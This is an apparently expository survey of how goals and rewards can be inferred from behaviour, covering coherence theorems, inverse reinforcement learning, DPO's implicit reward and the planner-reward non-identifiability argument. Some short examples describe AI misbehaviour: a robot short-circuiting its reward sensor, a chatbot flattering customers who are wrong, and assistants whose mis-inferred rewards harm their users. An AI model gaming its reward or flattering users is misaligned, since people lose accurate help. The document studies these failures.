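His main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a painting and a family photograph album, and still has none when a dollar is added to either. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would take whichever came with the dollar. The agent might swap the painting and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the painting alone, losing a dollar for nothing. It can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance what trades will be offered, this rule never requires it to act against its preferences, so an agent with incomplete preferences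 need not be exploitable.

Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. An agent that has given up the painting and the dollar, and then refuses to part with the album, acts as if it preferred the album. This reply works for a single series of trades, but if the same agent starts with the album on another day, it may accept the painting without the dollar. No utility function over the objects alone fits both days. A utility function that also depends on what the agent turned down earlier would fit, but the twitching robot counted as a maximizer because that kind of dependence was allowed.

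Bales's own objection to the theorem concerns continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, a 1% risk, or any smaller risk. This agent violates continuity, and many people would call it foolish. But each penny buys it a lower risk of disaster, so nobody can trap it into a guaranteed loss.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid exploitation completely. Company boards face ruthless competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when every member's preferences are consistent. Being exploitable in theory does no harm unless somebody knows about the inconsistency and can take advantage of it, and a person who wants to cheat an AI system could lie to it instead. Perfect consistency also takes computation that a system could use for other things. Bales therefore thinks the argument supports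 only the weaker claim that AI systems will face some pressure to behave roughly like maximizers of expected utility, mainly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

Even that claim would not help anyone predict behaviour without limits on the utility function, and Bales adds that the probabilities need limits too. He suggests that researchers could look for such limits in current training methods, or argue that advanced systems will tend to have fairly simple utilities. He acknowledges that knowing this much about a system's goals may be more useful than expected utility theory.

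The strongest defence of the coherence arguments is that people rarely apply them to behaviour alone. Almost every system has limited energy, time or money, and an observer who treats these as resources can often identify waste. If a warehouse robot values only deliveries and battery charge, it should not spend the night carrying an empty crate back and forth between two shelves. Shah accepted that the arguments have content in cases like this, where the resources are obvious. An engineer using them still has to find out whether those are the things the robot values, and a night of such trips would be evidence that they are not.

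## Recovering a reward from behaviour, from grid worlds to language models

An observer can build a reward to fit any policy, so finding one that fits tells us little about a system's goals. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the agent's own reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell began the modern work on this problem with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterizes all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. These always include the reward that is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy equally good. Fit alone therefore gives no reason to prefer any other reward.

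### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell's condition is that no change of action in any state would raise the agent's discounted total. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward of each state, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward from following the policy from each state onward. P_π contains the probabilities of reaching each state next when following the policy, and P_a contains those probabilities when taking action a instead.

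In the two-room house, suppose the reward depends only on the room and the agent always goes to the left room and stays there. The condition then reduces to R(left) ≥ R(right). The left and right rewards could be (1, 0), (5, −40), (−3, −10) or (0, 0), since all of these pairs satisfy it.

To choose among these, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. They also prefer sparse rewards, which are zero in most states, and so subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the rewards. In the house, the total margin is 2 × (R(left) − R(right)). If rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the rule selects 10 for the left room and −10 for the right when the penalty weight is below 2, and zero for both when it is above 2.

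The agent's behaviour doesn't show that it dislikes the right room as much as it likes the left, or that it is indifferent to the right room. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) makes the same point about an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A. A wide margin and a sparse reward are reasonable assumptions about some agents, but the observer brings them to the data.

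### What choice frequencies add

Suppose someone chooses tea on 73% of days and coffee on 27%. If this person always takes the best option, tea and coffee must be equally good, and the 73% has no significance. The frequencies become informative if we assume that the person is soft-optimal, meaning that the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value:

P(tea) = exp(r(tea)/τ) / [exp(r(tea)/τ) + exp(r(coffee)/τ)]

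The temperature τ controls how random the choices are. The probability of tea divided by that of coffee is 0.73/0.27 ≈ 2.7, which must equal exp(gap/τ), where the gap is tea's reward minus coffee's. With τ = 1, the gap is log 2.7, or about 1. If the person chose tea 95% of the time, the gap would be about 2.9. The zero reward now fits only someone who chooses each drink half the time.

This rule has two common justifications. Machine learning researchers usually assume that the agent values some randomness for its own sake and maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. Economists assume that the agent always takes the best option, but that each option's value includes a random component the observer can't see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with suitable distributions and units, these are the same model, so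 no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

Soft-optimality still doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, because a gap of 1 at a temperature of 1 produces the same choices as a gap of 10 at a temperature of 10. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

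One set of choice frequencies also can't refute the model if every option has some chance of being chosen, because the logarithm of each option's probability is always a reward that fits. Changing the options is a better test. If the café adds a second coffee identical to the first, the model predicts that tea's share will fall to 58%, given a reward of 1 for tea and 0 for each coffee. But someone who doesn't care which coffee they get would presumably still choose tea 73% of the time. Transport researchers face this problem when two routes share most of their roads, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes several corrections for it.

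### Potential shaping

When actions have later consequences, choice frequencies reveal differences in long-term value, which combine the reward an agent gets now with the rewards it expects later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards that make a policy π soft-optimal are exactly those of the form

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

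where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The observer can choose any function v, and each choice gives one reward. Under that reward, v(s) is the total value, including the entropy bonus, that the agent expects from state s onward.

Suppose an agent in the two-room house heads for the left room with probability 73%, whichever room it is in. The discount is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Two of the rewards that fit are:

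| Room and action | Plain reward (v = 0) | Deposit reward (v = 10 on the left, 0 on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| Left, switch | −1.31 | 8.69 |
| Right, stay | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Right, switch | −0.31 | −9.31 |

The deposit reward subtracts 9 when the agent chooses to be in the left room next and adds 10 one step later, whatever the agent does then. At a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now, so the two amounts cancel and don't affect any decision. Researchers call this kind of change to a reward potential shaping, and v is the potential.

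Counting the unknowns leads to the same result. A grid with 100 squares and four actions has 400 unknown rewards. The policy gives only 300 independent probabilities, because the four in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one value of v for each square.

Economists knew about this problem long before machine learning researchers did. They call the model dynamic discrete choice, and John Rust published a well-known method for estimating it in 1987. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the classical result on what can be identified from behaviour.

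The choice between the plain and deposit rewards matters if the house changes. Suppose the doors are rewired so that the agent lands in a random room whatever it does, but its reward still depends on its current room and chosen action. Its actions now affect only the immediate reward. An agent in the left room would choose "stay" 73% of the time under the plain reward, but "switch" more than 99.9% of the time under the deposit reward. Tran and colleagues similarly warn that a reward reproducing drivers' current routes may not predict how they will respond to a toll or a closed road.

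If the house stays the same, some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits. Under both the plain and the deposit reward, an agent that starts on the left and stays there collects 10 more in total than one that starts on the left, goes right and stays there. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that such differences never depend on v, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total. An observer can therefore compare policies using the log probabilities alone, as long as the environment and the discount do not change. They also show how to put confidence intervals on these comparisons without assuming a simple formula for the reward.

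Mistaking long-term value for reward can have bad results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a common method that learns rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but they may also care about where it leads. If they do, and each clip shows a single step, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

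Suppose someone dislikes riding the bus but takes it to reach a beach, which they can visit only rarely. Being on the bus has a high value because it leads to the beach. An assistant that treats this value as a reward may keep its user on the bus forever. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state version of this problem, the assistant's policy gets the lowest possible average reward.

### Fixing the reward of one action

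One way to determine v is to assume we know the reward of one action in every state. For instance, an economist studying purchases might assign zero immediate reward to buying nothing. The formula then gives one equation for each state, which is enough to solve for v and then for every other reward.

The recovered reward depends heavily on that assumption. In the two-room house, if staying has a reward of zero in both rooms, the same 73% behaviour implies a reward of 10 for switching from right to left and −10 for switching from left to right. If switching has a reward of zero instead, staying has a reward of about 0.53 on the left and −0.53 on the right. Both sets of rewards fit the behaviour perfectly, so the observer needs some other reason to believe that the action assumed to have zero reward really does.

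Van der Laan and colleagues extend this method by letting the observer fix the average reward of several actions in each state. This is useful when no single action is an obvious choice for zero reward, but the observer still has to know the average.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can change where every action leads, while the agent always acts optimally and its reward depends only on the state. The procedure has two stages:

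1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states to stay in. One environment can test many separate pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar contest finds the worst.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two extremes.

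With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to determine every reward to within 1% of the range between the worst and the best. No number of experiments can exclude the zero reward, since an indifferent agent might make all the same choices. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to succeed only for agents that are not indifferent. They also ignore differences in scale or by an added constant, because these never affect behaviour.

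A more realistic experimenter can only move walls. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a 10 × 10 maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With a single maze, the error was above 5 for all of the many mazes and penalty weights they tried. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, the error was 0.27. Choosing 25 mazes at random left an error of at least 0.97.

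Cao and colleagues prove that observing a soft-optimal agent with the same reward under two different discounts, or in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, identifies that reward up to an added constant. The rewired house meets their condition. The observations can also come from two different agents, provided they have the same reward, as in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

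*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when the method fails. Behaviour cannot distinguish the true reward from a new one if shaping the true reward gives that same new reward in both environments, using one potential in the first and another in the second. Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee each morning, and the choice has no effect on the weather. Making this person more patient would not change the choice, so comparing their choices under different discounts can't reveal whether they enjoy wet mornings.

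Whether different dynamics help identify the reward also depends on what the reward is a function of. The rewired doors distinguish the plain reward from the deposit reward only if the agent pays the deposit when it chooses to go left. If it pays when it arrives on the left, the deposit and refund still cancel in the rewired house, and in any other house with the same discount. So the observer must either assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, or find a way to vary the discount.

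A known deadline can replace a second environment if the reward stays the same over time. The agent's last move depends only on the immediate reward and any known final reward, while its earlier moves also depend on later rewards. In the two-room house, many observations of the last two moves would identify the whole reward up to a constant.

All these methods assume that the agent plans equally well in every environment. If a mouse doesn't yet know that a wall has moved, its detour will look like a preference.

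More observations don't help if they all come from the same situation. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this problem for agents who respond to each other, such as a poacher and a ranger. Suppose the ranger patrols the north of a park half the time. If the north is worth 4 to a poacher when the ranger is away and −2 when the ranger is there, it is worth 1 on average. If the south is worth 0, this poacher goes north 73% of the time, and so does a second poacher for whom the north is always worth 1. If the ranger starts patrolling the north every day, the first poacher will go there only 12% of the time, while the second will still go there 73% of the time.

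Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, the ranger cannot learn to patrol well from a fixed patrol, however much data it produces. Their method chooses patrols that provide information about the poacher's reward. Each fourfold increase in the number of interactions then roughly halves the ranger's shortfall from the best patrol. The guarantee requires a soft-optimal poacher whose reward is a weighted sum of known features.

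### Assuming that the reward is simple

An observer who can't run experiments may assume the reward has a simple structure. Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that may change over time, which gives the observer new free parameters at every step. They look for the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending the period that one constant reward can explain until no constant reward fits, and then starts a new period. They prove this gives the smallest number of changes.

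They also look for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without specifying the features in advance. That problem is harder, so they solve an approximate version.

A robot's behaviour could refute the claim that one fixed reward explains its whole day only if the observer limits in advance how many times the reward can change.

Without such restrictions, inferring a reward can be just another way to imitate the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the permitted rewards are the log probabilities of all the policies under consideration, finding the best reward is equivalent to finding the policy that gives the demonstrations the highest probability.

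They also study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For these rewards, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Their error measure excludes differences between rewards that don't affect the fit, so this result doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by shaping.

### The reward implied by a language model

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model's probabilities are known exactly. Developers often train these models on human preferences by first fitting a reward model R(x, y), which scores a reply y to a prompt x. They then adjust the language model's policy π to maximize

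expected R(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, π_ref, usually the same model before this stage of training. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the separate reward model. It relies on a short derivation:

1. The policy that maximizes the objective is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is soft-optimality again, with the reference model's probabilities as the starting point.
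2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
3. The usual model of human preferences depends only on the difference between the rewards of two replies. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.

Developers can therefore train the language model directly, so that β times the difference in log ratios matches people's choices. Suppose the reference model gives each of two replies a probability of 20%, and the trained model gives the first 40% and the second 10%. With β = 1, the implicit rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.4, so people should prefer the first reply 80% of the time. With the same two models and β = 0.1, they should prefer it only 53% of the time.

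The derivation also works in reverse. Any model that gives a positive probability to exactly the same replies as the reference model is the unique optimum for a reward equal to β times the log ratio of its probability to the reference model's. This is true of a model that answers every question with an insult, and of the reference model itself, whose implicit reward is zero for every reply.

The implicit reward also depends on the reference. If the reference had given the two replies probabilities of 80% and 10%, the same trained model would have a higher implicit reward for the second reply than for the first.

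So we can't infer whether a model has a goal from the existence of an implicit reward. The implicit reward becomes informative when someone fixes β and the reference model, then tests the reward's predictions on human choices held out from training. Even then, the test measures how well the reward predicts people's preferences, which may differ from anything the model pursues.

### A reward model inside every language model?

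Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. They treat the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities, as the long-term values of a soft-optimal agent. Subtracting the value of what comes next gives a reward for each token. When they add these up over a whole reply, the intermediate values cancel, leaving

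reward of reply = α log π(reply | prompt) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where α is the temperature. This is the result of Cao and colleagues applied to text. Adding the same number to all the logits after a given piece of text would change the reward of individual tokens without changing any probability, which is potential shaping again.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this method could not recover the true reward, even with perfect knowledge of the policy of the people who wrote the training text. They instead guarantee that if those writers were soft-optimal for the true reward, and the model closely matches their probabilities, then the model's comparisons between replies will be close to those the true reward implies.

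The assumption about the writers seems doubtful if the true reward is meant to represent honesty or helpfulness. People write for many reasons, and the formula assigns higher reward to more common text. If a misconception is nine times as likely as its correction after some prompt, then at a temperature of 1 its reward is higher by log 9, or about 2.2.

The formula can also favour short, safe replies. A stock phrase with a total probability of 1% has a log probability of −4.6, while a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 90% has a log probability of −21. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) analyses a bias towards trivial text when a model's log probabilities are used as the reward in open-ended writing. It proposes correcting this bias by comparing a specialist model with a generalist one.

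Li and colleagues report that their reward did better than prompting language models to act as judges, and that it could beat reward models trained on human preferences. They also prove that reinforcement learning with this reward can reduce how much small errors build up over a long reply. These results suggest that a model's probabilities contain useful information about quality. But if training kept the same entropy bonus, the best policy for this reward would be the original model, so any improvement has to come from changing the objective. For example, dropping the bonus favours the replies the model already considers most likely.

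### Implicit and explicit reward models

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the reward implicit in a language model's probabilities with an explicit reward, which is calculated from the network's hidden representation, the list of numbers it computes from the prompt and reply. Both started from the same language models and used the same preference data and training objective.

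Razin and colleagues found that a model's implicit reward could recognize correct answers even when the model failed to generate any. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, that a model has to learn to produce good replies before it can recognize them. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On new examples, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, although the model with the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

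This is possible because the implicit reward depends on changes in probability. Raising the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to 20 in a billion increases its reward by 3β, but the model would still almost never produce it.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to sensitivity to wording. Training that raises the probability of one reply may not raise the probability of another with the same meaning but different tokens, and may even lower it. An explicit reward depends mainly on the hidden representation, which can be similar for both replies.

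The researchers tested this explanation with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training each three times on a general preference dataset. Implicit rewards were usually less accurate than explicit ones, both on new examples of the same kind and on paraphrased or translated replies. On mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better, so they are not always worse. Still, anyone who uses a model's probabilities to infer what it values should check whether the answer changes when the same reply is worded differently.

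## Separating goals from irrationality

To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how well the agent pursues it. The usual assumptions are that the agent always takes the best action or that it is soft-optimal, meaning it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Many human mistakes fit neither assumption. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to a taste for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

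More data would not settle which explanation is right. Christiano points out in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation would have no guidance on how to separate the good part of the person's decisions from the bad part. The observer could imitate the person perfectly but would not know how to do better on the person's behalf. *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws a similar contrast between Dennett's intentional stance, which an observer adopts to predict behaviour, and ascribing preferences to people, which an observer does in order to satisfy them.

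### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is any procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). The observer knows π and has to infer both p and R.

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. One such planner outputs π for every reward function. Knowing only the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

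Suppose an aunt plays chess with her nephew every Sunday and always loses. In one game he attacks her queen, and she pushes a pawn instead of saving it. She may want to win and have missed the threat, or she may have seen the threat and want him to win. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that also fit:

| | Zero reward | Copied reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the queen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
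| Trade queens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the pawn (her move) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Planner | Indifferent: makes her moves whatever the reward | Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward |

The same construction works in every position, so each pair reproduces every move the aunt would make. The copied reward is much like the twitching robot's utility function. The first two pairs imply that she has never made a mistake, while the third implies that every move she makes is one.

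The pairs lead to different advice. An assistant that maximized the copied reward would tell her to keep playing exactly as she does. With the negated reward, it would recommend any move except hers, and with the zero reward, it would have no advice.

### Why more environments do not help

If the observer assumes that an agent is optimal, experiments like Amin and Singh's can identify the agent's reward almost completely. They work because this assumption fixes the planner, so each candidate reward implies particular behaviour in a new environment. The observer can rule out a candidate if the agent behaves differently.

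If the planner is unconstrained, the observer can always adjust it to keep the proposed reward consistent with the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer would therefore learn nothing new by watching the aunt play stronger opponents.

Shah and colleagues explain that requiring the planner to work the same way everywhere isn't enough either. A perfect player who wants to win would make the same moves in every game as a player who wants to lose but always does as badly as possible at getting what she wants. Changing the opponent, rules or board therefore wouldn't distinguish them.

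### The half-maximal regret bound

The regret of a policy π under a reward R is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy:

Reg(π, R) = V_R(best policy) − V_R(π)

where V_R is the expected total reward. Suppose an assistant has to choose a policy without knowing which reward is the right one. Then

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have under any reward.

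Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proves it for agents that may receive false reward signals. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, because water short-circuits its reward sensor. If any reading could be false, the robot has no reason to distrust the reading it gets in the shower more than the one it gets for baking cakes.

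The proof works by reversing the reward:

1. Take the reward with the largest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. A policy that achieves v has a regret of M − v.
2. Negate the reward. The best achievable total is now −m and the policy achieves −v, so its regret is v − m.
3. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

Suppose the aunt either wants to win, so that a win is worth 1 to her, a draw 0 and a loss −1, or wants to lose, so that the values of a win and a loss are swapped. A coach who makes her win has a regret of 0 if she wanted to win and 2 if she wanted to lose. A coach who arranges a draw has a regret of 1 in both cases, and no coach can guarantee a lower regret.

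This is a worst case over all possible rewards, including many that nobody would seriously consider. But an inferred reward can be nearly right and still be dangerous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls two railway switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A value function that is right about the first three settings but assigns 1 to the collision would lead a powerful optimizer to cause it. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, an error about a single outcome can cause such a catastrophe.

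### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's central claim is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, the same measure that AIXI uses to weight environments. Their argument about the degenerate pairs has three steps:

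1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair with another short instruction, such as "give 1 to the move this policy makes and 0 to the rest".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

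Suppose the aunt's policy takes a million bits to describe and each extra instruction takes 100 bits. Every pair that fits the policy takes at least 999,900 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100, so the degenerate pairs are within 200 bits of the minimum.

A similar argument applies to the true pair, whatever it is. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. If the aunt really wants to win but looks only two moves ahead, her play fits equally well with a pair in which she wants to lose and looks two moves ahead for the move that serves that goal worst. Adding the minus signs lengthens the pair's description by only a few bits.

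An observer who weights pairs as AIXI weights environments halves a pair's weight for each extra bit, so even a few bits could matter. But which pair needs the extra bits depends on the programming language. In a language whose standard search routine minimizes its objective, the negated pair could be shorter.

The regret bound and the theorem that any reward fits any policy are proved without any assumption about simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann also call a language c-reasonable if the instructions used above take at most c bits in it. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair, and negating both parts of a pair changes its length by at most c bits. The claim that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c is semi-formal, though it is hard to doubt for instructions this short. It is false for some languages, such as one in which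 the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes an enormous program, but the designer of that language would have to know the true pair already.

They conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the amount people would pay for goods was affected by the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of such effects in every situation. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so picking one reasonable pair seems to require information that the policy doesn't contain.

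Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalizing long running times does not exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward favours the zero reward, and requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a pair that uses the indifferent planner when the aunt plays white and the copied reward when she plays black.

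### Could Occam's razor still be enough?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the conjecture, arguing that the reasonable pair may be very complicated, but so is the policy, and the pair's complexity should be compared with that of the shortest program for the policy. Perhaps that program combines the aunt's wish to win with her habit of overlooking threats. If so, the degenerate pairs, which are built from her policy, would have to include this program and would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair.

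He also thought that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and degenerate combinations exist there too, such as empty initial conditions with laws that list everything that ever happens. Few people would conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict what happens, including what would happen in experiments that nobody performs. With unlimited data and computing power they could do this, but an observer who could predict every human action would still not know what people want. He added that a reasonable pair shows how far each of a person's decisions falls short of the best one, while a degenerate pair gives the same answer for every decision. The reasonable pair therefore contains extra information and should need a longer program. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes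 the conclusion, since the shortest program for the policy might already contain that information.

Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture lacks strong support. But his hypothesis would not remove the problem of negation, because the pair in which the aunt wants to lose would still be only a few bits longer. The hypothesis also requires the shortest program for human behaviour to divide neatly into a planner and a reward. He doubts this himself, and expects such a program to have many parts, so that people could dispute which are goals and which are flaws in pursuing them.

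*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes using simplicity differently, by scoring a utility function on how well the policy maximizes it, minus the complexity of the interpretation. The copied reward typically scores badly because it is about as complex as the policy. This method works best for capable agents. It would give a low score to the idea that the aunt wants to win, because she does so badly at it.

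### Learning biases from cases where the goal is known

An observer who knows what someone wants in some situations can study their mistakes there and allow for the same mistakes elsewhere. If the aunt enters a tournament with a large cash prize, she presumably wants to win. If she overlooks threats to her queen there too, her Sunday losses probably come from mistakes rather than kindness.

Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated agents moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. One agent planned optimally, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. For each agent, the researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner and used it to infer rewards. They then calculated how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred one:

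| Assumption about the agent | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Its rewards are known in 7,000 other grids | 89.5% |
| It is close to optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| It is soft-optimal | 79.7% |
| It is always optimal | 67.0% |
| None: planner and reward learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last method was the worst at finding the goal and recovered almost nothing of the reward, but it predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, while no other method predicted more than 64%. An observer who judged the methods by their predictions would therefore have chosen this one.

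Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network planned only approximately. For the optimal agent, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for a planner learned from known rewards. The exact algorithm also did better on all five biased agents without noise, although it assumed no bias. But it recovered only about 9% for the noisy version of the optimal agent. Shah and colleagues concluded that practical systems would need to combine learning from data with what people already know about human biases.

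Their method requires the agent to plan the same way in every task, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption about people. The aunt, for example, may concentrate harder when money is at stake.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to beliefs. Behaviour alone cannot identify an agent's reward, beliefs and discount together. But we can reasonably assume that a tennis player who is serving has a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If we also place some restrictions on the form of the player's beliefs, we can infer what the player expects each serve to achieve from the serves they choose.

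Knowing a person's bias can make their goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole wherever the larger reward is, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals where it is. The difficulty comes from not knowing how someone's choices depart from rationality.

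### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers have to add what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. These concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as "she wants to win the tournament" or "people are usually close to optimal". Because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we already share many such assumptions. They hope that a small number will be enough for observers to work out the rest from data.

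Asking the aunt what she wants does not remove the need for assumptions, because her answer is another action. The indifferent planner produces the words "I wanted to win" just as it produces her pawn moves. To treat the words as evidence of her goal, the observer must assume that people generally know what they want and say so honestly. That is usually a sensible assumption, but perhaps less so if the aunt is being kind to her nephew.

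### What changes for trained AI systems

Engineers can inspect an AI system's internal mechanism, which may answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice's cards are so strong that only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and expect that he will because he seems so confident. If Alice were a program, its code could show whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

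Some designs make it easy to separate goals from irrationality. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) notes that in AIXI-like agents, the planner and the utility function are separate modules, so any planner can work with any utility function. An engineer could test the planner by replacing the utility function. If the behaviour stays the same, the planner is indifferent. If the agent starts to do well according to the new utility function, the planner is neither indifferent nor anti-greedy.

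A trained neural network usually has no such labels. Its developers can read every weight and test the network on as many inputs as they like, which nobody can do with a person. But they still have to interpret what they find. Even Alice's code is informative only if a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A quantity inside a network that rises whenever the network is about to win could be part of a forecast or part of a goal.

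Developers also know the training objective, and could infer the system's biases by assuming that it pursues that objective. But whether it does is often the very thing they want to find out. Suppose a customer-service chatbot, trained on replies that human raters liked, keeps agreeing with customers who are wrong. It may aim to resolve complaints and overestimate how much agreement helps, or it may aim for agreement and be good at getting it. If developers improved its planning, it should start correcting customers in the first case and become better at flattering them in the second. Developers can run this experiment more easily on a chatbot than on a person, but to interpret the result they must know that the change improved the planning without changing the goal.

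## Budget choices by GPT and the test for a utility function

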